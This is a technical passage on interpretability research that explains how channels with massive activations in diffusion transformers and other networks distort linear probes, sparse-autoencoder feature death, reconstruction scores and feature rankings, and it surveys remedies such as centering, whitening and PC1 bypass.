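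A researcher can prevent this by standardizing every channel of both networks with statistics from the training images, then choosing the learning rate and any weight penalty separately for each network. *Representation by Design in Generation* does most of this for its DiTs, standardizing the features, trying many learning rates and using no weight penalty. For a regression probe, one can also compute the optimum directly by solving a linear system with one row per channel, which is easy for 3,072 channels. If the exact probe gives the same predictions from raw and standardized features but the probe trained by gradient descent does not, the training procedure causes the difference.

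As with centering for matching, the statistics must come from the timestep at which the probe will be used. In a probe trained on several timesteps at once, a massive channel also indicates the timestep, and a single average cannot center the channel at every timestep.

Choosing the layer can introduce the same bias before any probe is trained. Xiang and colleagues propose monitoring layers without labels by scaling each feature vector to length one and measuring how widely the vectors spread. This measure agreed well with probe accuracy in their U-Nets. In a DiT with massive channels, the scaled raw vectors would be nearly identical, so the measure could rank layers with smaller massive channels above layers with more useful information.

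Standardizing all channels makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how much of the problem the massive channels caused. Measuring that for FLUX would take three runs of the same probe: on raw features, with only channels 154 and 1446 standardized, and with all channels standardized. If the second run recovers most of the difference between the other two, the massive channels are responsible; if it recovers little, the cause is uneven scaling among the ordinary channels.

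## Why do channels with a large mean leave sparse-autoencoder features dead?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) sets most of its outputs to zero, and Simon and colleagues found that channels with a large mean can make most features zero on every input before the first training step. A feature that is always zero doesn't affect the reconstruction, so its weights receive no gradient. Training therefore can't correct those weights for a massive channel, even though the SAE's encoder, like a linear probe, learns a weight for every channel.

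In many networks, especially in biology and vision, 50 to 95% of SAE features are dead, according to Simon and colleagues. The same SAE settings gave almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Dead features waste capacity. If 70% of a dictionary of 32,000 features is dead, the SAE can represent at most 9,600 concepts.

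### Before the first training step

When training starts, the SAE's biases are zero and each feature's encoder weights form a random vector w of length one. Let μ be the average of all token vectors. The feature's pre-activation, the value it has before the SAE decides what to set to zero, is then

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The term w·μ is the same for every token, and only w·(x − μ) depends on the input. If w·μ is far below zero, the pre-activation is negative at every token and the feature never fires. The feature fires at every token if w·μ is far above zero.

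In Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, the massive channel averages −44.5, and the rest of a token's vector has a length of about 15. With 2,432 channels, a random weight has a typical size of 0.02, and the varying term has a typical size of 15/√2432, or about 0.3. A feature that starts with a weight of +0.03 in the massive channel has a constant term of −1.3, more than four times the typical varying term, so almost no token can make it fire. With a weight of −0.03, it would be positive at almost every token. Only features with a weight close to zero in that channel switch on and off depending on the image.

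In a TopK SAE, a feature can also be dead because it never ranks among the top k. When the constant terms differ between features by much more than the varying terms do, the same features rank at the top for every token. A feature with a moderately positive constant term then passes the ReLU (the step that sets negative values to zero) but is never selected.

### Predicting how many features die

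Simon and colleagues derived the share of dead features from the outlier severity,

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ is the vector of the channels' standard deviations. Because w is random, w·μ follows approximately a normal distribution across features, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d, where d is the number of channels. For a given feature, the varying term is also roughly normal across tokens, with standard deviation ‖σ‖/√d. Among N tokens, its largest value is about C standard deviations, where C is the point that a normal variable exceeds once in N draws. For N = 100,000, C is 4.26. A feature therefore dies at the ReLU if its constant term is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation of the constant terms cancels d and gives

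share silenced by the ReLU = Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

For a TopK SAE with n features, the bar is higher than zero. If γ is large, the value needed to reach the top k is about the same at every token. It lies t_k standard deviations above zero in the distribution of constant terms, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). This gives

share that never reaches the top k ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

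With k = 64 and 8,192 features, t_k is 2.42. The formulas then predict the following:

| γ | Silenced by the ReLU | Never in the top k |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 20 | 42% | 99% |
| No upper limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The last column gives the total share of dead features in a TopK SAE. It includes the features in the middle column, because a feature that never rises above zero can't reach the top k either. The ReLU share cannot exceed half because a random weight vector is as likely to point along μ as against it. The TopK share approaches 1 − k/n, at which point the same 64 features fire at every token.

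The predictions depend only weakly on the number of tokens, since C rises from 3.72 for 10,000 tokens to just 4.75 for a million. Other assumptions matter more. The derivation treats tokens as independent and assumes that every feature's varying term has the same spread, but the spreads differ when a few directions hold most of the variance. The TopK formula also assumes that the bar for entering the top k stays fixed from token to token, and in synthetic tests it was accurate only when γ was above about 3.

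The normality assumption can also fail. In layer 29 of ESM3, a protein language model, the largest varying term was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, so some tokens activated features that should be dead under the formula. In ESM3 and a related protein model, the ReLU silenced 5 to 15% fewer features than predicted in layers with γ between about 5 and 15.

### Evidence, including one image generator

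Simon and colleagues set γ directly in synthetic data, and the share of dead features always rose as γ increased. Changing the spread at a fixed mean had the same effect as changing the mean, so the share depends on the ratio of mean to spread.

They then measured γ and initial death in 454 layers of 19 pretrained models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for the ReLU and 0.89 for TopK, with nothing fitted to the data. Layers of the same network resemble each other, so this is weaker evidence than 454 independent cases. But γ and death also varied together across layers within model families, so the correlation doesn't come only from differences between protein and text models.

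One of the 19 models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, is an image DiT and contributes 37 of the 454 layers. Applying the theory to DiTs is therefore less of an extrapolation than the paper's summary of its models as "language, vision, protein, and genomic" suggests. At layer 4, 61% of features in a TopK SAE were dead at initialization. This corresponds to a γ of about 2, a value at which the formula is only rough. The inputs were 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 photographs, which are very unlike the large pictures this model generates. The list of models doesn't include the timestep, although the size of the massive channel depends on it.

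AlphaFold 3, the most extreme case, doesn't count as a second diffusion model here, because Simon and colleagues took their activations from a part of it that does no denoising. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a large trunk that processes the molecules, mainly in 48 "pairformer" blocks, and then passes the result to a separate diffusion module, which generates the positions of the atoms. The activations came from the pairformer's single representation, a vector of 384 channels per token.

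### Why training revives features slowly

The decoder bias b_dec could solve the problem by learning μ, because the SAE subtracts this bias from every token before encoding. Simon and colleagues studied what happens instead, mostly on synthetic data.

Features that pass the ReLU but miss the top k recover fairly quickly. The few features that fire on every input first learn to reconstruct the mean, which requires large activations. Their activations then shrink, so the activation needed to reach the top k falls and other features begin to fire. At γ = 20, recovery took about 200,000 steps, even with the bias frozen.

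Features silenced by the ReLU depend on the bias. With a frozen bias, they stayed dead permanently. With a trainable one, recovery slowed sharply as γ rose:

| γ | Share of the mean learned by the bias |
|---|---|
| 5 or less | about 99% after 200,000 steps |
| About 20 | about 90% after 2 million steps |
| 30 or more | 50–70% after 2 million steps |

At γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of features were still dead at the end.

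The bias learns the mean slowly for two reasons. First, a change in an encoder weight is multiplied by the input, while a change in the bias is only added. In a channel that averages −44.5, changing a weight by 0.01 moves the pre-activation by 0.45, but the bias has to change by the full 44.5 to match the mean. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at a rate of 0.0001 the bias could cover only about 10 in 100,000 steps, even if it never changed direction. Second, the active features soon reconstruct the mean, which removes most of the error that would push the bias towards it. When Simon and colleagues trained only the bias at γ = 20, it learned 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. In normal training, it had learned only 87% after a million steps.

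The time dead features take to recover depends on the absolute size of the mean as well as on γ. A layer of ESM3 and the AlphaFold 3 representation both had a γ of about 15, and about 98% of the autoencoder features for each were dead at the start. But the mean vector was 160 times longer in AlphaFold 3, and after the same amount of training, 98% of its features were still dead, compared with 83% for ESM3.

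As the active features shrink, features shut out by TopK recover, but some of the active ones fall below zero and the ReLU silences them. These new dead features cancelled about half of the recovery at γ = 20 and nearly all of it at γ = 30. The same happened in Stable Diffusion 3.5. In an SAE on layer 37, near the end of the network, the share of features that were positive but never in the top k fell by 79 percentage points, while the share silenced by the ReLU rose by 76. After 100,000 steps, the bias had learned less than 0.3% of the mean.

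These dynamics explain the mixed results of AuxK, an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error the active ones leave. AuxK also applies a ReLU, so it gives no gradient to a feature whose pre-activation is negative, and it doesn't noticeably speed up the bias's learning. But it can keep the pre-activations of features that miss the top k from falling below zero. At a γ of 10 to 20, many of the persistently dead features died by missing the top k and then falling below zero, so AuxK makes a large difference. Above about 30, most had negative pre-activations from the start, so AuxK gives them no gradient.

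This limit has exceptions. In one synthetic experiment at γ = 40, AuxK eventually brought the number of dead features close to zero, after about 800,000 steps. In another at the same γ, more than 84% of features stayed dead at all but the highest learning rate.

### Centering

If the constant term w·μ causes the deaths, removing it should prevent them. Simon and colleagues removed it by starting the SAE's bias at the average activation, which has the same effect as subtracting that average from every token. Without any auxiliary loss, this reduced initial death from 83% to near zero in ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold 3. Death rates hardly changed in GPT-2 and other models with a low γ. Because the intervention changes only the offset, it is stronger evidence than the correlations that the constant term causes the deaths.

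The surviving features were also more useful. Simon and colleagues took 187 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a protein database, and counted a concept as recovered if at least one SAE feature predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7. (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of cases detected.) These are the results for a middle layer of ESM3, with k = 16:

| Features in the SAE | Concepts without centering | Concepts with centering |
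|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centered SAE recovered more concepts than an uncentered one four times its size. Dead features help explain this, since only about 1,400 of the 8,192 features in a similar uncentered SAE with k = 64 were alive. On synthetic data, where the true directions are known, the best-matching SAE feature for each true direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without.

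A few tokens with extreme norms can distort the mean, so centering on it can leave more features dead. In layer 3 of DINOv3-B, 58% of features were dead without centering and 92% after centering on the mean. Simon and colleagues therefore recommend centering on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all tokens, which left no features dead in that layer. The mean and geometric median were nearly the same for 15 of their 19 models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5. This is expected in a DiT whose massive channels are large at every token, because no small group of tokens then distorts the mean.

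Centering prevents the feature deaths caused by the offset, but features can still die for other reasons. A centered ReLU SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5 started with no deaths from the offset but still lost about 80% of its features when the penalty on activation strengths was too high. With reasonable settings, centering also seems to help on other image DiTs. Xu and colleagues found that it increased the share of features in use in every matched comparison on two of them.

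### Why LayerNorm does less

Dividing a token by its own standard deviation multiplies all its pre-activations by the same positive number, which preserves their signs and order, so the same features are dead at initialization. Subtracting the token's own mean also makes almost no difference, as is the case when matching features by cosine similarity.

LayerNorm can still help during training. In the ESM3 layer, about 75% of features were dead at the end of training without any remedy, 25% with AuxK, 20% with LayerNorm and a further rescaling, and almost none with centering. The LayerNorm version also recovered fewer concepts than the centered one. The rescaling probably helps because it shortens the mean vector, so the bias doesn't have to move as far.

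Recording activations after the network's own LayerNorm may work much better, because that LayerNorm has a learned multiplier for each channel. OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes a TopK SAE, trained on a birdsong recognition network, in which about 80% of the features were dead from the start. The cause was one channel out of 1,024, whose values ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625 across 300,000 tokens, while the others mostly stayed between −10 and 10. The network's next LayerNorm had a multiplier near zero for this channel, and training worked normally on activations recorded after it, though the page gives no death rate for the new SAE. AdaLN supplies such multipliers in a DiT, so recording after AdaLN should reduce γ there too, but the SAE would then describe a reweighted version of the residual stream.

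### When centering is not enough

Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, is the main exception. In its middle layer, centering reduced the share of initially dead features only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. This is because four of the layer's 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Features aligned with these components vary strongly and fill nearly all the top-k places, while the rest vary too little to be selected.

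PCA whitening, which equalizes the variance in all directions, reduced initial feature death to zero in every model. Standardizing each channel separately still left 49% of features dead in Evo1, because it doesn't remove the correlations between channels. The drawback of whitening is that the SAE must reconstruct directions that originally had almost no variance as accurately as the dominant ones.

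Simon and colleagues suggest whitening when the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that share the variance, is below about 2% of the number of channels. This threshold is too high for some networks. Layer 4 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 has an effective rank of about 44, or 1.8% of the number of channels, and centering alone left no dead features there. Every layer in their table that needed whitening was below 1.5%.

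### Estimating γ for a diffusion transformer

Massive channels in DiTs fit the pattern that raises γ because they are large at every image token. In a language model, a massive activation at one starting token adds little to the average over a long text. Gan and colleagues' figures for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX allow a rough estimate, under the same assumptions as before about the massive channels' spread and the ordinary channels.

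| | Length of mean, ‖μ‖ | Length of spread, ‖σ‖ | γ | Predicted dead at start (TopK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 45 | 15 | 2.9 | 83% |
| FLUX | 52 | 14 | 3.6 | 89% |

The true values of γ may be somewhat lower, since a few ordinary channels vary much more than the median suggests. For channels 200 to 300 times the median, γ is modest because thousands of small channels add up to a considerable spread. So a channel can be massive by the 100-times rule without producing a very high γ. Ten channels with a mean of 316 have the same effect on γ as one channel with a mean of 1,000, even if none of the ten stands out.

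FLUX's massive channels also vary between tokens. By the same estimate, they would hold about two-fifths of the total variance after centering. The variance is far less concentrated than in Evo1, so whitening is probably unnecessary, although correlations between the ordinary channels could change that.

Measuring γ properly takes one pass through the network and no SAE training:

1. Collect token vectors from many images at the block and timestep where the SAE will be used.
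2. Apply LayerNorm, without learned multipliers, to each token.
3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of every channel over all tokens.
4. Divide the length of the vector of means by the length of the vector of standard deviations.

The second step is only for the measurement, and the SAE can still train on the original vectors. Without this normalization, differences in length between tokens inflate σ and hide the problem. In DINOv3-7B, the normalized γ was typically 5.3 times the raw γ, and layers with a higher raw γ actually tended to have fewer dead features.

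One can also measure the initial death rate without the formula, by drawing several thousand random encoder vectors and counting how many never fire on 100,000 tokens. This measurement includes the effects of heavy tails and low rank.

Gan and colleagues found that massive activations in DiTs grow as the timestep falls, so the inputs to an SAE trained on several timesteps have several different means. Suppose a massive channel averages 20 at a noisy timestep and 45 at a cleaner one, with a spread of 15 in the remaining channels at both. The raw γ is 1.3 at the noisy timestep and 3.0 at the cleaner one, but only 1.7 if half the tokens come from each, because the difference between the two means adds to the spread. Subtracting the pooled mean of 32.5 leaves an offset of −12.5 at the noisy timestep and +12.5 at the cleaner one. This is probably too small to kill many features, but it could make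 some of them fire mainly at one timestep, regardless of the image.

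## Can a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction score be trusted when a few channels dominate?

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that its reconstructions capture. The remainder is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). When a few channels dominate, explained variance can be close to 100% even though the SAE misses much of the information in the other channels. This can happen because the formula counts a constant offset as variance, or because one channel varies so much that the others barely affect the total.

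### A constant offset that counts as variance

Some researchers compute a single variance over the values from all tokens and channels. A channel that is always 45 doesn't vary between tokens, but it still adds to this variance because it differs from the other channels.

Take a network with 1,152 channels. One is fixed at 45, and the other 1,151 vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The mean square of all entries is (45² + 1,151)/1,152, or about 2.76, and the pooled variance is almost the same because the average entry is only 0.04. Now replace the SAE with a constant output that gives each channel's average for every token. The error is zero in the large channel and has a variance of 1 in the others, so the score is

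1 − 1.00/2.76 ≈ 64%

although the output contains no information about any token. If the variance is computed separately for each channel and then summed, the same output scores 0%.

In general, the constant output scores about γ²/(1 + γ²), where γ is the outlier severity, and pooling understates the FVU by a factor of 1 + γ². With the previous section's rough estimates of γ, the constant output would score 89% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 93% on FLUX. An SAE that missed 30% of the real variation in FLUX would still score about 98% explained.

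Xu and colleagues use the pooled formula for their DiT autoencoders, one of which scores 99.97% while using 1.5% of its features. They don't report channel averages, so it is unclear how much the offset contributes to the score. Pooling doesn't change the ranking of SAEs trained on the same activations, because they share the same divisor, but it distorts comparisons between layers or networks. *DifFRACT* (2026), which trains transcoders on a DiT, avoids the problem by dividing the error by the sum of the per-channel variances. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict a feedforward layer's output from its input. An easy check for any formula is to score the constant output, which should get zero.

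### One direction that holds most of the variance

Computing the variance per channel doesn't help when a dominant channel varies strongly between tokens. The first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, can point almost entirely along such a channel. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied the consequences in ten language models and the vision transformer DINOv2. They subtracted the average activation before training their language-model SAEs and measured variance around the average, so a constant offset can't explain their results.

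Let w be PC1's share of the variance. Errors along PC1 and errors perpendicular to it add up, so

FVU_total = w · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w) · FVU_rest

An SAE learns to reconstruct PC1 very accurately because errors there cost the most. In Delisle and Tan's language-model SAEs, errors along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total. Without that term, the formula becomes

FVU_rest ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w)

The total score therefore understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 1/(1 − w). The measured values agree closely with this prediction:

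| Model | w | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Measured ratio | 1/(1 − w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.888% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 892 | 893 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| DINOv2-base | 96.19% | 0.0131 | 0.343 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 0.067 | 0.217 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| DINOv2-base with registers | 4.00% | 0.428 | 0.441 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside PC1. Comparing networks by total score can also be misleading, as the two DINOv2 rows show. The SAE explains 98.7% of the total variance without registers and only 57.2% with them, but the errors outside PC1 are much closer, at 0.343 and 0.441.

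The total score has some value because the network may need PC1. When Delisle and Tan replaced every token's PC1 value in Qwen-2.5-7B with the average, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. An SAE meant to stand in for the activations has to reproduce this direction. But a high total score is almost no guide to how well the SAE reconstructs the rest of the vector. In one set of GPT-2 runs, a penalty on activation strengths left an average of only 0.05 features active per token. Those SAEs still explained 95.4% of the total variance, but their FVU outside PC1 was 1.004, slightly worse than a constant output would score.

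An overall score can also be high when reconstruction fails on particular tokens. Naihin and Stambler trained an SAE on the language model Qwen3-8B that explained 77% of the variance overall. For the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, explained variance was −184, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. The SAE's reconstructions of these tokens were 9.5 times as long as the originals. An ordinary average over all tokens could not reach 77% if a quarter of them scored −184, so the overall figure must weight tokens differently.

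### Different features in every training run

A dominant PC1 also affects which features the SAE learns. Suppose a token's PC1 component has length 100. One feature that points along PC1 can reconstruct it with a strength of 100. Two features tilted 60° away from PC1 in opposite directions, each with a strength of 100, can reconstruct it equally well. Each contributes 50 along PC1, and their perpendicular parts, about 87 each, cancel.

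Any sideways direction combined with any tilt below 90° gives an exact solution, so there are infinitely many. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active features, so its training loss doesn't favor any one of the exact solutions within that limit. Which one it learns can then depend on its random starting weights. If two SAEs both have a 60° tilt but in perpendicular sideways directions, their features have a cosine similarity of only 0.25.

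Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each model from different random starts. They counted a feature as shared if a feature in the other run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. About half of all live features were shared, compared with at most 2.6% of "tiles", their term for features that point partly along PC1. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its live features. But at tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in three of the models pointed at least slightly along PC1.

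Tiles also distort rankings of feature importance. Researchers often measure a feature's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much worse the model's predictions get. In the example, removing one of the two tilted features leaves a sideways error of 87 in a direction where the original token had no component. The feature therefore looks very important, though most of the damage may come from the loss of cancellation between the two features. Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the sideways part of each of the 50 top-ranked features, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four models, this caused 88 to 100% of the damage that removing the whole feature did.

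In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Anyone who studies only the top of such a ranking is therefore mostly studying features specific to one run. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 holds 69 to 78% of the variance, about 90% of the top 50 features recurred.

The size of the effect depends on how importance is measured. GPT-2's massive activations occur mainly at the first position of each text. When Delisle and Tan left that position out of the ranking, the shared portion of the model's top 50 features rose from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. Replacing a feature's positive values with other positive values from the same feature, instead of with zero, raised it to 83%. In Pythia-1.4B, another language model, the same replacement gave only 27.5%, so zeroing does not fully explain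 the effect.

### Repairs

Delisle and Tan's main repair is PC1 bypass. They compute PC1 from centered activations, subtract each token's component along it, train the SAE on what remains and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the models with unstable rankings, the shared portion of the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8 to 4.9% in the other language models. Bypass uses one extra number per token, the PC1 component. When they removed one SAE feature to compensate for it, 99.4% of the improvement remained in Qwen and 68 to 80% remained in three other models.

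If an SAE is already trained, one can exclude features that point partly along PC1 from the importance ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded those whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01, which removed less than 4% of live features. Of the 50 most important features left, 77.5 to 96% recurred in other runs. This fixes the ranking, but it doesn't change the reconstruction and so doesn't fix the score.

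A penalty on the sum of activation strengths discourages the tilted solution, because the two tilted features in the example have a total strength of 200, while the single aligned one has 100. Adding this penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2 raised the shared portion of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. This supports the explanation, but not in its simplest form, which predicts one aligned feature. Instead, the number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to 1,307, and 72% of them now recurred. L1 SAEs, which have such a penalty built in, shared at least 95% of their top 50 in all eight models tested. The penalty needs tuning, however. The nearly inactive GPT-2 SAEs with the 95.4% score had a penalty of the same nominal strength, in runs with slightly different training settings.

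Whitening also reduces PC1's influence on training. This comparison on Qwen-2.5-7B gives every method 64 active features, except bypass, which gets 63 and the PC1 component:

| Treatment of the input | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond centering | 0.00040 | 0.323 |
| PC1 bypass | 0.00025 | 0.202 |
| Whitening | 0.00096 | 0.196 |
| Normalizing each token | 0.00059 | 0.474 |

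Whitening has the worst total score of the four, with 2.4 times the error of the untreated SAE, but the lowest error outside PC1. A dominant PC1, unlike pooling, can therefore reverse the ranking of SAEs trained on the same network. On Gemma-2-2B, however, whitening slightly increased the error outside PC1.

Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by choosing five of the 50 top-ranked features and copying their strengths from one sentence to another. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded PC1-aligned features, it worked in 9% of cases in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

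### What the repairs did not improve

Bypass hardly changed how well SAE features predict known properties of a text. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 selected features for four tasks, such as recognizing the topic of a news item. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. With a single feature, the changes ranged from −2.6 to +1.8 points. This is unsurprising because PC1 contains little information about these tasks. Removing PC1 from the full activations changed classifier accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and classifiers trained on PC1 alone were 38 to 40% accurate, only slightly better than guessing. Selecting for informative features will mostly exclude the tiles anyway.

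Naihin and Stambler did improve probing with a different change, an encoder that activates a feature based mainly on the token's direction rather than its length. Explained variance stayed at about 77%, while the accuracy of the best single feature, averaged over eight tasks, rose from 66.7% to 81.3%. Two SAEs with the same reconstruction score can evidently differ greatly in how well their features match concepts that people recognize.

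On DINOv2, the closest of these models to an image generator, bypass reduced the error outside PC1 only from 0.343 to 0.333. It also made features less reproducible, with the shared portion of the dictionary falling from 28.8% to 16.6%. In the language models, about half of all features often still failed to recur after bypass, so PC1 explains why the top-ranked features are unstable but not why SAE features are unstable in general.

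### Does the problem carry over to diffusion transformers?

The FVU formula follows from geometry, so it holds for any network. Whether it matters for DiTs depends on w, and values of w from language models may not carry over. In language models, massive activations often occur at very few tokens, which remain far from the mean even after centering. In GPT-2, leaving out the first position lowers w from 97% to 4%. In DiTs, the massive channels are large at every image token, so centering removes most of their size.

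The figures published by Gan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of w, the massive channels' share of the centered variance, at a single timestep. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the massive channel would hold about 0.1%, too little to affect the score. In FLUX, the larger of the two massive channels, channel 1446, would hold about 36% by itself. The score would understate the error in the other channels by a factor of 1.6, or 1.8 if the two massive channels vary together. If the published spreads are variances instead of standard deviations, the factor is at most about 1.1. All these values of w are well below those of the Gemma models, whose rankings were stable, so rankings at a fixed timestep seem likely to be stable too.

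The reconstruction score is more misleading when an SAE is trained on several timesteps, because the score also rises when the SAE reproduces the timestep, which the researcher already knows. In the previous section's example, the massive channel averages 20 at a noisy timestep and 45 at a cleaner one. The difference between those averages makes up 41% of the pooled variance, and the score understates the remaining error by a factor of 1.7. If the channel's average instead rises from 5 to 45, the factor is 2.8.

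Subtracting each timestep's own average removes this effect. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) goes further and standardizes every channel separately at each timestep. According to *SharedSAE* (2026), TIDE, an SAE for DiTs, receives a scale and shift that depend on the timestep. *DifFRACT* computes each channel's variance over all timesteps together, so its divisor still includes changes in the average between timesteps.

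Even with good normalization, the reconstruction score isn't enough to judge an SAE's quality. Yeung and colleagues compared two SAEs on DiT-XL/2 that reconstruct activations about equally well. One was similar to TIDE. The other learned from whole sequences of timesteps, using only the part of each activation that the previous one doesn't predict. The researchers changed the image class partway through generation and trained a classifier to find the step of the change from the SAE features. The classifier was right 51% of the time with the TIDE-like SAE and 80% with the other, compared with 33% for guessing. With only the five most informative features, the gap was smaller, at 54% and 62%.

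Whether the reconstruction score can be trusted when massive channels dominate depends on w, which can be computed from one covariance matrix without training an SAE. A researcher would collect residual stream vectors from many images and compute w three times: at a single timestep, over all timesteps after subtracting one common average, and over all timesteps after subtracting each timestep's own average. If w is below 0.1 each time, the total score understates the remaining error by at most about 11%. If only the second value is high, centering by timestep is enough. If w stays high at a single timestep, researchers should report the FVU outside PC1 alongside the total score and confirm any ranking of features with a second training run. For FLUX, the second principal component needs the same check, because two massive channels can produce two dominant directions.

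## How does input normalization change sparse autoencoders trained on diffusion transformers?

Xu and colleagues found that centering the activations kept more SAE features in use at every DiT layer they tested, while rescaling without centering had no consistent effect. The extra features improved control over the generated images mainly when the SAE had few usable features without centering.

These results come from the 150 SAEs that Xu and colleagues trained on two DiTs, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. Both networks have 1,152 channels and can generate an image in one step, so each SAE saw activations from a single timestep. The researchers recorded the residual stream after blocks 2, 8, 14, 20 and 26, counting from zero. At each block they trained L1, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with 18,432 features under five input settings:

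| Setting | What the SAE receives | Starting value of the SAE's bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | Raw token | Zero |
| Mean centering | Raw token | Average of 65,536 tokens |
| Geometric-median centering | Raw token | Geometric median of the same tokens |
| LayerNorm | Token minus its own mean, divided by its own standard deviation, times √1152 | Zero |
| RMS scaling | Raw token divided by one number for the whole dataset | Zero |

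RMS scaling differs from RMSNorm, which computes a separate divisor for each token. RMS scaling shrinks the average and the spread equally, so it leaves the outlier severity γ unchanged. If a large average leaves features dead, as Simon and colleagues found, only the two centering settings should help at the start of training.

Xu and colleagues did not measure massive channels. They give no channel averages, medians or values of γ, so their results show the effect of removing the whole offset, but not how much of it comes from massive channels. Related networks seem to have such channels. Gan and colleagues plotted them in PixArt-α, and Turri and colleagues reported them in SANA 1.5 under their rank-based definition.

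### Features in use

Utilization is the share of features that fired at least once in the 256,000 training tokens before the chosen checkpoint. The table gives it in percent for the TopK SAEs, which always have 64 active features per token.

| Network and block | None | Mean centering | Geometric median | LayerNorm | RMS scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint, 2 | 17.7 | 35.0 | 97.9 | 22.9 | 9.3 |
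| SANA-Sprint, 8 | 52.3 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 62.7 | 29.2 |
| SANA-Sprint, 14 | 78.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 80.9 | 55.0 |
| SANA-Sprint, 20 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 88.1 |
| SANA-Sprint, 26 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, 2 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, 8 | 61.9 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 50.9 | 57.6 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, 14 | 65.5 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 73.7 | 54.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, 20 | 68.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 77.8 | 54.6 |
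| Nitro-1-PixArt, 26 | 56.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 57.8 | 56.8 |

Centering raised utilization in all 60 matched comparisons across the three SAE types. The gain was often larger for L1 SAEs than for TopK SAEs. At block 14 of SANA-Sprint, for example, mean centering raised an L1 SAE's utilization from 19.9% to 85.7%. Utilization in JumpReLU SAEs never exceeded 24.0%, even with centering.

LayerNorm raised utilization in eight of the ten TopK comparisons, by at most about ten percentage points, but lowered it in eight of ten L1 comparisons and seven of ten JumpReLU comparisons. It had helped much more in Simon and colleagues' ESM3 experiment, and the size of the inputs may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues' LayerNorm gives every token a length of about 1,152, so a channel that holds half of the squared length has a value of about 815. At their learning rate, the bias can move only about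 10 during training, which is far too little to learn an average that large.

RMS scaling lowered TopK utilization in seven of ten layers, although it should not affect which features start out dead. It can still affect training, because Adam takes steps of about the same size regardless of input scale. The drop may also be partly due to chance, since Xu and colleagues trained each SAE with only one random seed.

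The same caution applies to block 2 of SANA-Sprint, the only block where the two kinds of centering gave very different results. A few extreme tokens could have pulled the mean away from the geometric median, as in Simon and colleagues' DINOv3 example. But the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs at this block had nearly the same utilization with either kind of centering, so an unlucky training run could also explain the difference.

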